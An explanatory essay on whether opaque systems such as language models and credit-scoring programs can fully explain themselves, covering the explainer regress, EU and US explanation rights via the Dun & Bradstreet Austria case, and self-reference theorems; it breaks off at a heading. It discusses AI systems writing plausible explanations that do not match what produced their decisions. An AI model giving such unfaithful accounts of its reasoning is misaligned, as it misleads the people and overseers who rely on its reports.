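# Can a complex system fully disclose how it works when it produces the disclosure itself?

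## How the regress arises

An account of a complex system explains how the system works or why it gave a particular output. It can be a text, diagram, log or score. Regulators, auditors, courts and engineers ask for accounts of software they cannot follow, and so do people whose loans, diagnoses or prison terms depend on it. A complete account would let a reader work out the system's behaviour on every input, while a partial account omits or simplifies some of the mechanism. An account is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Many accounts are plausible but unfaithful, so a reader needs some reason to believe one.

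An explainer also has to produce the account. It can be another system, a human expert, or the system itself, according to Bohlender and Köhl (2019) in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*. Their running example is a car navigation system that takes the driver off the motorway and straight back on because of an accident report in its message log. The log is enough explanation for an engineer, but the driver needs a symbol on the map. A separate program could draw that symbol, or the navigation system could draw it itself. The choice hardly matters for a navigation system, but it matters a good deal once the system is so complicated that nobody can check the symbol against the log.

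### Language models and opacity

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, are complex systems. A language model takes text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. The model's parameters are numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit a vast body of text, and afterwards they normally stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes this process as a pipeline, x → h → y, where x is the input, h is the internal representation that passes through a stack of layers, and y is the output.

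The perceptron, a simple 1950s ancestor of these networks, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights are parameters, the sum is an activation, and a person can check the whole calculation on paper. A large language model does billions of comparably simple operations for each token. People can inspect each one, but the model as a whole is still opaque, in the sense that they cannot follow the steps that lead to the output.

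The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Ordinary ignorance is enough to meet the weaker definition. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes that how books are bound is opaque to most people, though anyone could learn it. Essential opacity is more troublesome because X cannot overcome it by learning. Both definitions depend on who X is, and Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, stresses that people differ both in what they know about a model and in what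 they need to know.

Humphreys argued that no person can examine and justify every element of a computer simulation, because the computation is too fast and too complex. A full record might not help. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water: its owner would have a "mountain of computer tape" and would still have to find the turbulence in it. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2019) points out that the obstacle is size rather than speed. A person can read the log after a fast run has ended, but checking every line of a long computation could take more than a lifetime. A trace of one run also shows only the path from one input to one output.

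Creel also separates three objects that a person might want to see into:

- the algorithm, which is the abstract rule that turns inputs into outputs (functional transparency);
- the realization of that algorithm in code (structural transparency);
- a particular run, on particular hardware and data (run transparency).

A person can have any one of these without the others. A climate model may have a tidy algorithm on paper, but years of local patches to the code may have changed what it computes. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and no one can discover that by reading the algorithm or the code. As Creel notes, someone with the parameters of a fairly small image classifier could trace every artificial neuron's response to a picture and still not know why the network classifies it correctly. The algorithm that matters there is the one training produced,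 which nobody wrote down. A developer who publishes a language model's code and parameters has therefore disclosed much about its structure but little about its algorithm.

### From A to P

The usual remedy is a second program that explains the first. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, an article on medical AI, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that this only moves the difficulty to the second program.

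Let A be a program that sorts pictures of skin lesions into classes such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and ordinary mole. A is accurate, and a physician can often verify its diagnoses but cannot tell how it reached them. Let P be an interpretable predictor, a second program that offers a set of procedures p₁, p₂, … pₙ, each describing relations among the variables and functions in A. For example, P might connect a lesion's size, shape and colour with A's diagnosis. Let S be a person who believes that P has made A transparent.

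S has a convincing heatmap or decision tree and believes that it represents what happens inside A. The picture alone can't justify that belief, because it would look just as convincing if P had grouped the cases in a biased way or ignored variables on which A depends. So S needs a reason to trust P. If S was going to trust A because somebody had made its workings visible, then to be consistent, S should require P to be transparent too. But Durán and Jongsma argue that P is itself opaque, and a third program that explained P would raise the same problem. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, call this the algorithm regress. They propose trusting A for its reliability without making its workings visible, an approach that Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends to algorithms across the sciences.

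The argument is good, but it needs a more careful account of what P is. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) uses the notation g = E(h), where a method E takes a model h and returns an explanation g. The decision tree in front of S is g. Anyone can read a tree with six branches, so the tree itself doesn't start a regress. The regress starts from doubt about E and about whether the tree matches A. If E is a short published program, a competent engineer can examine it and find out how it works, so the regress ends after one step. If E is itself a neural network, the question of how it works has no such answer. Some current research builds explainers of this kind. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the explainers are language models trained to answer questions about the internals of other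 language models. So the regress is real, but it depends on the explainer being opaque.

S could also test P without inspecting its internals, for instance by darkening the lesion in the picture and checking whether A's verdict changes as P predicts. Such tests are useful but limited, because two programs can produce the same outputs in different ways. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explaining model that used race could copy the predictions fairly well, but it would then falsely tell a defendant that race was the reason. Rudin also objects that engineers must now troubleshoot two models instead of one.

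Critics have mostly objected to the definitions. Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, thinks that Durán and Jongsma conflate different types of opacity. In machine learning, opacity usually means a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale, and Mishra finds it unclear why an interpretable predictor would not be enough to address it. This seems right about intelligibility, since P's sole function is to restate a pattern in human terms. But it doesn't settle whether to believe the restatement, which can be easy to read and still wrong. *Response* (2026) rejects the framing entirely, arguing that an unexplained correlation is not the same as opacity, and recommends rigorous validation and open performance figures. This recommendation is closer to Durán and Jongsma's own reliability view than the paper's tone suggests.

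A faithful account of A would show which features A relies on, but not whether A is right about skin cancer. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful account of a perfectly reliable model would not establish that nature works the same way, because neither faithfulness nor reliability involves comparing the model's mechanism with nature's.

### Three problems that look like one

Talk of a regress tends to cover three different problems, and an outside explainer disposes of only one of them outright.

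The regress of explainers is the problem that an opaque explainer needs an explainer of its own, and so on without end. For example, a hospital might buy a neural network that writes out reasons for the skin classifier's verdicts. If nobody can follow how this second network arrives at those reasons, the hospital needs a third to explain the second. The problem remains if the explainer belongs to an outside firm, because that firm's neural network is just as opaque. If the outside party is a human expert who works by hand, the chain usually ends there in practice, though mainly because people accept experts' explanations without examining how their brains produce them.

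Self-inclusion arises when a system explains itself, since a complete account must also cover the process that produces the account. When a bank asks its language model why it turned down an application, the model computes the answer with the same parameters it used for the decision. A complete account would have to cover that second computation as well, and the text covering it would come from a third. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), the reply to "why?" is another round of next-token prediction, and it gives a story about the subject matter with no trace of the mechanism. The paper adds that people are in a similar position, because nobody who explains a remark reports on neurons. The worry is older than language models. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whose *The Sensory Order* is the subject of *Beyond Complexity* (2011), is commonly read as showing that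 a mind can never fully explain itself and can reach only an "explanation of the principle". An outside explainer removes self-inclusion, because the process that writes the account is not part of the system being explained. For a system that does explain itself, theorems on self-description determine how much of its own explaining process the account can cover.

One fault can also corrupt both a system and its explainer when they have a common origin. Suppose a lender trains a scoring model on records that wrongly list the residents of one district as defaulters, and trains an explaining model on the same records. The explanations will make the residents' low scores look justified, and comparing the two models will not reveal the error.

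Creel reports a case from cosmology that shows the value of separate origins. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model in two standard software packages, CLASS, written in C, and CAMB, written in Fortran. The results disagreed, and comparing them exposed integration errors that the field had not known about. Had both packages used the same faulty routine, they would presumably have agreed, and the error would have remained. An outside party therefore avoids the problem of common origin only if its data and tools are separate too, since an auditor who relies on the lender's records will carry over any mistakes in them.

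Bohlender and Köhl expect that a faithful explanation needs an explainer with deep access to the system's internals. A copy of the model, or a tool that its developer built, can have that access, but an outsider often has only the system's inputs and outputs.

### The argument in full

Together these problems make up an argument against complete disclosure. Its strongest version runs as follows.

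1. People may rely on an opaque system only if they have a complete account of it that they can follow and have good reason to believe.
2. Every account has an explainer, which is the system itself, something of common origin with the system, or something separate.
3. If the system itself is the explainer, a complete account must also cover the process that produces the account, and no system can achieve that.
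4. A report on a system's workings that comes from the system, from a copy of it or from a tool it built gives people no good reason to believe the report.
5. If the explainer is separate, people have good reason to believe its account only if they have a complete account of the explainer, which they can follow and have good reason to believe.
6. Every separate explainer that is equal to the task is opaque as well, so premise 5 applies to the explainer's explainer, and so on without end.
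7. A complete account of an opaque system is too long for any person to follow.
8. Therefore nobody has a complete account of an opaque system that they can follow and have good reason to believe.
9. Therefore nobody may rely on an opaque system.

Premise 7 alone implies line 8, without any regress. Its best support is Rudin's remark that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model. A language model's code and parameters are a complete account in the strict sense, since anyone with enough computing power could run them to work out the output for any input, but no person could follow that account. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, reports the same tension as a dilemma in which explanations of deep networks lose either accuracy or usability.

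Premises 4, 5 and 6 are worth including because they also raise problems for partial accounts. A reader can read all of a one-page summary but still needs a reason to believe it. Durán and Jongsma's regress depends on premise 5, which fails if there is any way to check an account without first understanding whatever produced it.

Premise 1 is a different kind of claim because it concerns what people need. Demichelis (2026), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, accepts something close to line 8, calling the hope of complete transparency vain, and holds that people can rely only on partial interpretations. Bohlender and Köhl would probably not grant premise 1. They define an explanation relative to an aspect of a system and a group of people, and they doubt that any single explanation of a whole system exists. Anyone who agrees with them can accept line 8 and deny line 9.

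## What accountability requires of an account

According to Premise 1 of that argument, relying on an opaque system requires a complete account of it. Whether people need one depends on who they are and what they want to do with it. A customer challenging a refusal, an engineer repairing the program, and a judge deciding who pays damages each need different information.

A dispute in Austria shows that even a modest account can go badly wrong. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But that score showed very good credit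 standing, so the agency's short, readable account apparently described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

### Actors and forums

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. He counts the relationship as accountability only if the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still obtain redress, and because some verdicts are favourable.

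CK's dispute has all these parts. The agency is the actor. The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to explain itself, and in October 2019 a federal court found that it had explained too little. But no consequences followed, because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had told CK nothing new since the judgment. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates accountability from the "non-committal provision of information". By that standard, CK had so far received only information, which was itself doubtful.

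Under this definition, a program that writes an explanation of itself is not the actor, because it has no obligation to explain and faces no consequences if the explanation is false. When a bank forwards reasons that its language model wrote, the bank is giving the account and has to answer for it.

### What each purpose needs

The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, says that holding someone to account involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and sanctioning whoever falls short. These tasks require different information. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that what people need to see usually depends on the right they want to exercise: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." She is quoted in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026),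 a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC.

To contest a single decision, CK needs to know which of her data the agency used and how they affected the result. She can then argue that an entry is out of date, that her address should have no bearing on a phone bill, or that a person should review the case. She can do this without knowing the whole mechanism, because she does not need to know how the program scores anyone else. But the reasons she is given must be the real ones. If the agency blames her address when the program relied on her age, she will waste her effort contesting something that did not affect the result.

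Correcting an error can take even less. If the agency has the wrong date of birth on file, CK only has to see the file. An error in the program is harder to correct because an engineer has to find the faulty part. That may mean looking inside the program, but only at whatever contributed to the failure. Finding the fault may not be enough to fix it. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that an explanation can describe a model truthfully and still leave its developers unable to change the behaviour as they wish. Developers can relabel data, retrain the model or filter its outputs, but none of these is guaranteed to work.

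Discrimination rarely shows up in one person's explanation. "Your address lowered your score" sounds neutral until somebody compares scores across districts and sees who lives in them. An investigator therefore needs the list of factors and the results for many people, which no single applicant has. That comparison can reveal unequal treatment even if the investigator doesn't know how the model works. Finding out whether the model used ethnicity itself or something correlated with it does require knowing how it works, and Rudin's re-arrest example shows how easily a second model built to explain the first can get that wrong.

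Blame and liability depend largely on what people did. A court wants to know who chose the training data, who tested the system, and who ignored warnings. It also has to decide whether the fault caused the harm. The mechanism matters a good deal here, because a claimant has to connect what happened inside the system to the output that hurt them. The law can avoid this difficulty by changing who has to prove what. Chung and colleagues describe a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, under which courts would in some circumstances have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. They thought a company wanting to rebut the presumption would probably have had to publish data sets and methods in far more detail than a consumer could use. Under such a rule, the injured person can be compensated even if nobody ever produces a good account.

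Preventing a repeat requires the most from an account, because the account has to identify a cause general enough to predict the next failure as well as explain the last one. It can still leave out a lot. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of a driver who stalled the engine by forgetting the clutch. That explanation omits nearly all the physics and chemistry of the car, but it is true and sufficient for the next drive. The essay argues that omissions do harm only if they change where a person should intervene. Someone who wants a guarantee that no input will ever trigger the fault again needs a claim about the system's behaviour on every input. Of the people in these examples, only that person needs anything close to a complete account, and even for them a proof about that one fault might be enough.

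### Whether seeing inside is the point

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, go further in *Seeing without knowing* and dispute the common assumption that whoever can see a system can know how it works and therefore govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency, four of which apply directly to accounts that a system produces about itself.

An organisation that has to be open can conceal the part that matters by releasing so much material that nobody finds it. This used to take some effort. A language model can now easily write hundreds of pages about its own decision, and the important sentence may get lost in them even if nobody planned it.

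Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency favours seeing over understanding. People often learn how a complicated thing works by interacting with it and watching the results, so a finished description is less useful to them than the chance to interact. A self-explanation is a finished description, even if it sounds conversational. A reader can test the system by changing the application and submitting it again, but asking the model follow-up questions only produces more text from the same source.

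Systems also change, and an account describes only the version that existed at some moment. Suppose a lender's supplier updates its model in March, and in April a customer asks about a refusal in February. The updated model did not make that decision, and may write a fluent explanation of it even if it would have decided differently.

Finally, disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act on it. This is close to Bovens's point about consequences, and CK's years of litigation illustrate it.

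All four problems can arise even when the disclosure is faithful, so seeing inside a system is not enough for accountability. The case that it is also unnecessary rests on Ananny and Crawford's alternative of looking across a system, at the people, data and institutions that make it work, instead of only into it. For example, a regulator might discover that a scoring program rejects residents of one district three times as often as their neighbours with the same repayment record. The regulator would not need to understand the program's parameters to order the lender to stop using it.

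Those who still want the mechanism disclosed can cite Bovens. He denies that transparency amounts to accountability, but he calls open government and freedom of information very important prerequisites for it. A forum needs some information before it can ask questions. Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can read.

The most concrete answer came from the Vienna Administrative Court, where CK sued to have the 2019 ruling enforced. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency had to give CK the personal data it had processed, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The agency should also supply a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.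 The court reasoned that without some means of checking, every controller (the organisation responsible for processing the data) could give out incorrect information, and the right to an explanation would be worthless.

This is a strong reply for a formula with a handful of factors, because CK or her lawyer could redo the sum. It is weaker for a neural network. An expert with the parameters and CK's data could rerun the network and confirm her score, but not that the reasons in her letter were the ones that mattered. Ananny and Crawford are persuasive about governing, but the Vienna court was worried about lying, and somebody needs access to more than the explanation to check for that.

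### What the Court of Justice decided

The Vienna court referred its questions about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing. Scholars had argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that it does.

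The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and the controller cannot withhold it because the process is complex. The Court of Justice of the European Union's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used in the decision and how. The Court linked these requirements to people's rights under the GDPR to demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, which they can hardly exercise without knowing the reasons for it.

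Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough, though the controller may supply them as extras. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, one that tells CK how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for the recipient to determine that it is accurate. The Court of Justice considered this question together with others and did not grant a right to verify the explanation itself. It said that CK can check her personal data under a different part of Article 15, and that she can obtain the credit profile the operator relied on. If that profile differs from the result she received, the agency has to explain the difference. The judgment therefore requires a faithful account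 but gives the recipient few ways to check it.

The agency's main defence was trade secrecy. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business secret, and the Court found that such a blanket exclusion conflicts with the GDPR. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting access may see.

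This could matter a great deal for accounts that a system writes about itself, because an official with access to the real workings could compare them with the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court could receive the secret material and independently check that the explanation was true. In its answer, the Court mentioned only the weighing of interests. Supervisory authorities have a general power to obtain all the information they need for their tasks, so they can make the comparison, but the judgment doesn't require them to.

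### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains another right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that people make with a machine's help. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for recruitment, education, law enforcement and creditworthiness. It covers decisions that a deployer (an organisation using an AI system) bases on such a system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A recital that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* reproduces narrows this to decisions based "mainly" on the system's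 output.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right does. CK would therefore still rely on the GDPR, while Article 86 would probably help an applicant whose loan officer relied on a score but made the final decision.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act as a whole became applicable. An amending EU regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most of the duties for high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, the new date is 2 December 2027. The postponement does not mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their dates,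 and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only those three sections as moving to 2027 and 2028.

Article 86 may nevertheless bind hardly anyone yet. The amendment postponed the rules that make an Annex III system "high-risk". Article 111(2), also amended, exempts operators of high-risk systems that reached the market before Chapter III applies, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Read literally, these provisions put every Annex III system now in use outside the Act, including Article 86, until at least December 2027. A claimant could answer that Annex III already identifies the systems and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 by name if they had meant to, but the literal reading looks stronger. Anyone with a grievance in December 2026 would do better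 to rely on the GDPR if it covers the decision.

### Refusals of credit in the United States

American law imposes a narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, creditors must give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. Chung and colleagues quote the implementing rule, section 1002.9(b)(2), which requires the statement to "indicate the principal reason(s)". A creditor can't meet this requirement by citing only its internal standards or by saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

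In 2024 Chung and colleagues described the duty to give specific reasons as the only binding rule on explainability in US law. Congress wrote that duty into the statute, so a regulator cannot abolish it by rewriting the rule or withdrawing guidance.

Chung and colleagues also think the rule excludes any black-box system from which a lender cannot isolate the main factors. That may be too optimistic. A lender with an opaque model can buy a second program that ranks the factors and print the top few in its letters, which would look specific whether or not the ranking was right. The sentences their paper quotes set no standard for such a program, although the paper warns that even state-of-the-art explanation methods often produce erroneous, misleading or incomplete results.

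### Completeness and authorship

None of these rules requires a complete account. The GDPR requires an account short enough to understand, Article 86 the main elements of a decision, and the American rule the principal reasons. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, can impose penalty payments on companies to compel "correct or complete answers or explanations" during an inspection, and can fine companies that supply misleading information. But a complete answer to an inspector's question covers much less than a complete account of the system. These laws therefore do not support Premise 1. They allow people to rely on opaque systems provided that those people can explain particular decisions.

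The three duties also do not depend on who or what produced the account. They fall on the controller, the deployer and the creditor, and a bank could comply by having its language model write the letter, as long as the letter was true. This makes sense in Bovens's terms, because the bank is the actor and should face the consequences of a false letter no matter who drafted it.

The bank may not know that the letter is false. Dun & Bradstreet could at least have compared what it told CK with its own scoring rule, but a bank whose only source is the model has nothing comparable to consult. BEUC wants explanations to let consumers recognise infringements, including the use of biased data. Yet a model that learned from biased records can produce a description of its decision that doesn't reveal the bias, and the bank may pass it on in good faith. Penalties give the bank a reason to find out how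 the decision came about, but not a way to do so. If it relies on the model for an answer, that answer depends on what a system can state about itself.

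## What a system can and cannot state about itself

According to premise 3 of the argument against complete disclosure, a system that explains itself must also describe the process that writes the explanation, and no system can do that. The requirement is reasonable, but the claim that no system can meet it is mathematical and, as stated, false. People often confuse it with some similar claims that are true.

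### A map of England in England

The idea behind premise 3 predates computers. In the Gifford Archives' *Supplementary Essay*, the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagines levelling a piece of English ground and drawing a perfect map of England on it. The map must show every contour and marking on the country's surface, natural or artificial. Because the map is itself one of those markings, it must contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain a still smaller one, and so on without end. An observer who found a map with no map inside it would know that the mapmaker had failed. The maps shrink towards a single point, and the ground would have to be infinitely divisible to hold them all.

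Royce knew that nobody could build this. He wanted to show that one simple plan can require infinitely many parts, and he connected this idea to the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite collection as one whose members can be paired one to one with the members of only part of it. The whole numbers can be paired with the even numbers (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6), but ten coins can't be paired with nine of them. A computer's memory is finite, like the coins, so no part of it can hold a separate cell for every cell in the whole.

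The Osher Map Library describes a real attempt at something similar, a one-ninth scale model of the English village of Bourton-on-the-Water that the owner of a local pub built there in the 1930s. A house nine metres high is one metre high in the model. It would be 11 centimetres high in a model of the model, 1.2 centimetres in the next and 1.4 millimetres in the one after that, and the builder would soon have to stop.

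### A program that prints itself

Royce's argument works for maps because a map represents each detail of the ground with a separate detail. A written description can avoid this by including an instruction to use the same words twice.

Suppose a clerk receives this order: Write down the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write down the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:". A clerk who obeys will produce an exact copy of the order, including the part in quotation marks. Programmers do the same in code. This program, in the language Python, prints its own complete text without reading it from a file:

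```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name s. The template contains the opening of the first line, a slot (%r), a line break (\n) and the second line, in which a doubled percent sign will print as a single one. The second line puts a quoted copy of the template into the slot and prints the result, which matches the two-line program character for character.

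The program uses its stored text both as an instruction that lays out what it will print and as data that it copies into the slot. This avoids an endless series of smaller copies, because the template contains only a slot where Royce's map would need another map.

The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, proved in 1938, implies that a program can, in general, disclose its own complete code. For any computable procedure that takes a program's text and some other input, there is a program that does, on every input, exactly what the procedure would do with that program's own text. In the simplest case, the procedure prints the text, and the resulting program prints itself. The procedure could also score a loan application before printing the text, which gives a scoring program that discloses its own code, including the lines that do the disclosing.

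Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, derives the self-printing program from two of Kleene's results, the s-m-n theorem and a close relative of the theorem above. Each program is assigned a number from which a computer can recover the program's text. The s-m-n theorem allows a computer to build a fixed value into a program, so for any number y it can construct a program r(y) that ignores its input and prints y. The second result is that any computable way of turning programs into programs leaves the behavior of at least one program unchanged. Applied to r, this means that for some number n₀, program n₀ behaves exactly like program r(n₀), which prints n₀. Program n₀ therefore prints its own number, which is a complete description of the program.

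So a system can output a complete account of itself, and premise 3 is false. How long that account must be, whether anyone could read it, and whether anyone should trust it are separate problems. The programmer Ken Thompson demonstrated the problem of trust by hiding a back door in self-reproducing code.

Kleene's theorem guarantees that a self-describing program with the desired behaviour exists, but not that an existing program can describe itself. A trained language model may well be unable to recite its parameters, which is consistent with the theorem. The ordinary software that runs the model can simply copy out the parameter file along with its own code. A system without access to its own code has to infer its rules from its behaviour, and Svozil notes that no general method for such inference exists.

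### Predicting one's own answer

A system that has its own full text does not necessarily know everything that follows from it. Svozil calls self-representation "no entitlement to omniscience". The simplest demonstration uses only a device that answers yes or no.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) treats observation, prediction and memory as forms of inference. An inference device has a setup, which includes both its configuration and the question somebody asks it, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device infers a quantity, such as tomorrow's weather, if for each possible value of that quantity there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "is this the value?". The answer must be correct in every possible history of the universe in which the device has that setup.

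A minimal example in Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, has only three possible histories. With the weather as the quantity to predict, it looks like this:

| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

In setup 1, the device answers "will the sky be clear?", and its answer is right in both histories in which that setup occurs. In setup 2, it answers "will the sky be cloudy?", and is right again. The device therefore infers whether the sky will be clear or cloudy.

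Suppose somebody asks the device, "Will your answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong, because its answer was not no. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because its answer was no and it should have said yes. No setup can make the device answer correctly, because it would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no.

Wolpert shows that every inference device has a question it cannot be sure of answering correctly. This is true however much computing power the device has, and even if the universe is finite and perfectly predictable. The device would still get the question wrong if a programmer stored the correct answer in it beforehand. The result holds even though the definition of inference counts answers that are right by accident.

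The trick is a diagonal argument. It starts with a numbered list of properties, each of which is either true or false of any given number. We then define a new property that is true of 1 exactly when the first property is false of 1, true of 2 exactly when the second is false of 2, and so on. The new property differs from each listed property at that property's own number, so it cannot be on the list. Svozil uses such an argument to show that no sufficiently rich system can express all of its own properties.

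A different machine may be able to answer the question that the first cannot. An engineer who can read the wiring may see that the device always outputs yes when somebody asks about its own answer, and can report this correctly. Wolpert proves that for any single quantity there is some device that infers it. But no single device can infer everything, even if it is made up of several devices. Suppose a company builds a second device for the questions the first cannot answer correctly, a third for those the second cannot, and an overseer that picks the right device for each question. The whole assembly is also an inference device, so it cannot correctly answer the same question about its own answer.

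Mutual checking is also limited, because no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other, so that neither controls what the other has to answer. Suppose somebody asks Bob, "Will Alice's answer be yes?", and at the same moment asks Alice, "Will Bob's answer be something other than yes?" Bob is right only if the two answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so however clever they are, at least one of them is wrong.

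Two AI systems that audit each other cannot both be infallible about the other's answers, so having each vouch completely for the other does not work. This limit matters less to an auditor than it may appear, because one system can still infer the other. In a group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the rest.

### The exact present state

A system that knows its own rules may still be unable to report its exact present state. Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or partly by chance.

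In the classical case, an observer cannot distinguish all the states of a system that contains it because, as *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains, the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. Suppose a machine has three bits of memory and uses two of them to record its own state. The three bits have eight possible states, but the two-bit record has only four possible values. If the record is 01, the machine may be in state 010 or 011, and the record doesn't show which. Adding a bit to the record doesn't help, because the machine also gains that bit and then has sixteen possible states, while the record has only eight values.

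There would be an exception if the machine were wired so that its third bit always copied the first. Only four states would then be possible, so the record would identify each of them. But very little of a real computer's memory is redundant in this way.

*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a diagonal argument. Aerts calls an observation perfect only if it would be right whatever state the observed system was in. A detector with its needle stuck on "yes" might be right half the time, but it observes nothing. The same standard is useful for judging explanations. If a system would have given the same reason whether or not that reason had affected its decision, its explanation is no evidence that the reason affected the decision.

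A system can still record an earlier state of every part of itself except the part that holds the record. A laptop does this when it saves its working memory to disk before switching off. The copy can be exact because it leaves out the part of the disk where it is stored. A language model that reports on its activations is in a similar position, because writing the report produces new activations. Its parameters normally stay fixed, so Breuer's theorem doesn't prevent their publication.

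### A logger that must log its own logging

Engineers run into Royce's problem when they keep logs. Suppose a regulator tells a bank to log every write that its lending system makes to storage. The system makes 1,000 writes in a day, and a program called a logger makes an entry for each. But each entry is also a write to storage, so the rule requires 1,000 more entries, which require another 1,000. The logger could cover a whole batch with one entry, but that entry would need an entry as well.

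Self-reference solves part of the bank's problem. The final entry could read, "Entry 1,001: the logger wrote entries 1 to 1,001", which covers the 1,000 earlier entries and itself. This completes the log if it only has to list the writes, for much the same reason that a program can print itself. But if every entry must also give the time at which its write finished, the logger cannot complete the log, because it has to compose each entry before that time.

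The bank can avoid the problem by stating that the log covers every write except the logger's own. This is usually acceptable, because a logger is a short program that does the same thing each time, and an engineer can read its code. The risk is a fault in the logger. If it skips all entries after midnight, the log will look as if there were no writes after midnight.

Another solution is to have a second system log the first logger. If the first stopped writing at midnight, the second system's log would show it. But the second system's own writes go unrecorded unless a third system logs them. The first logger can't log them, because each write by one would then trigger a write by the other, endlessly. So the chain has to end in something that people accept for other reasons, such as a device simple enough to inspect by hand.

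When a language model explains a decision, the bank has the same options. It can say that the explanation leaves out the computation that produced it, or it can have separate software record that computation. Neither is dishonest, but a bank that leaves that computation out and says it has disclosed everything is claiming too much.

### What a program will do in general

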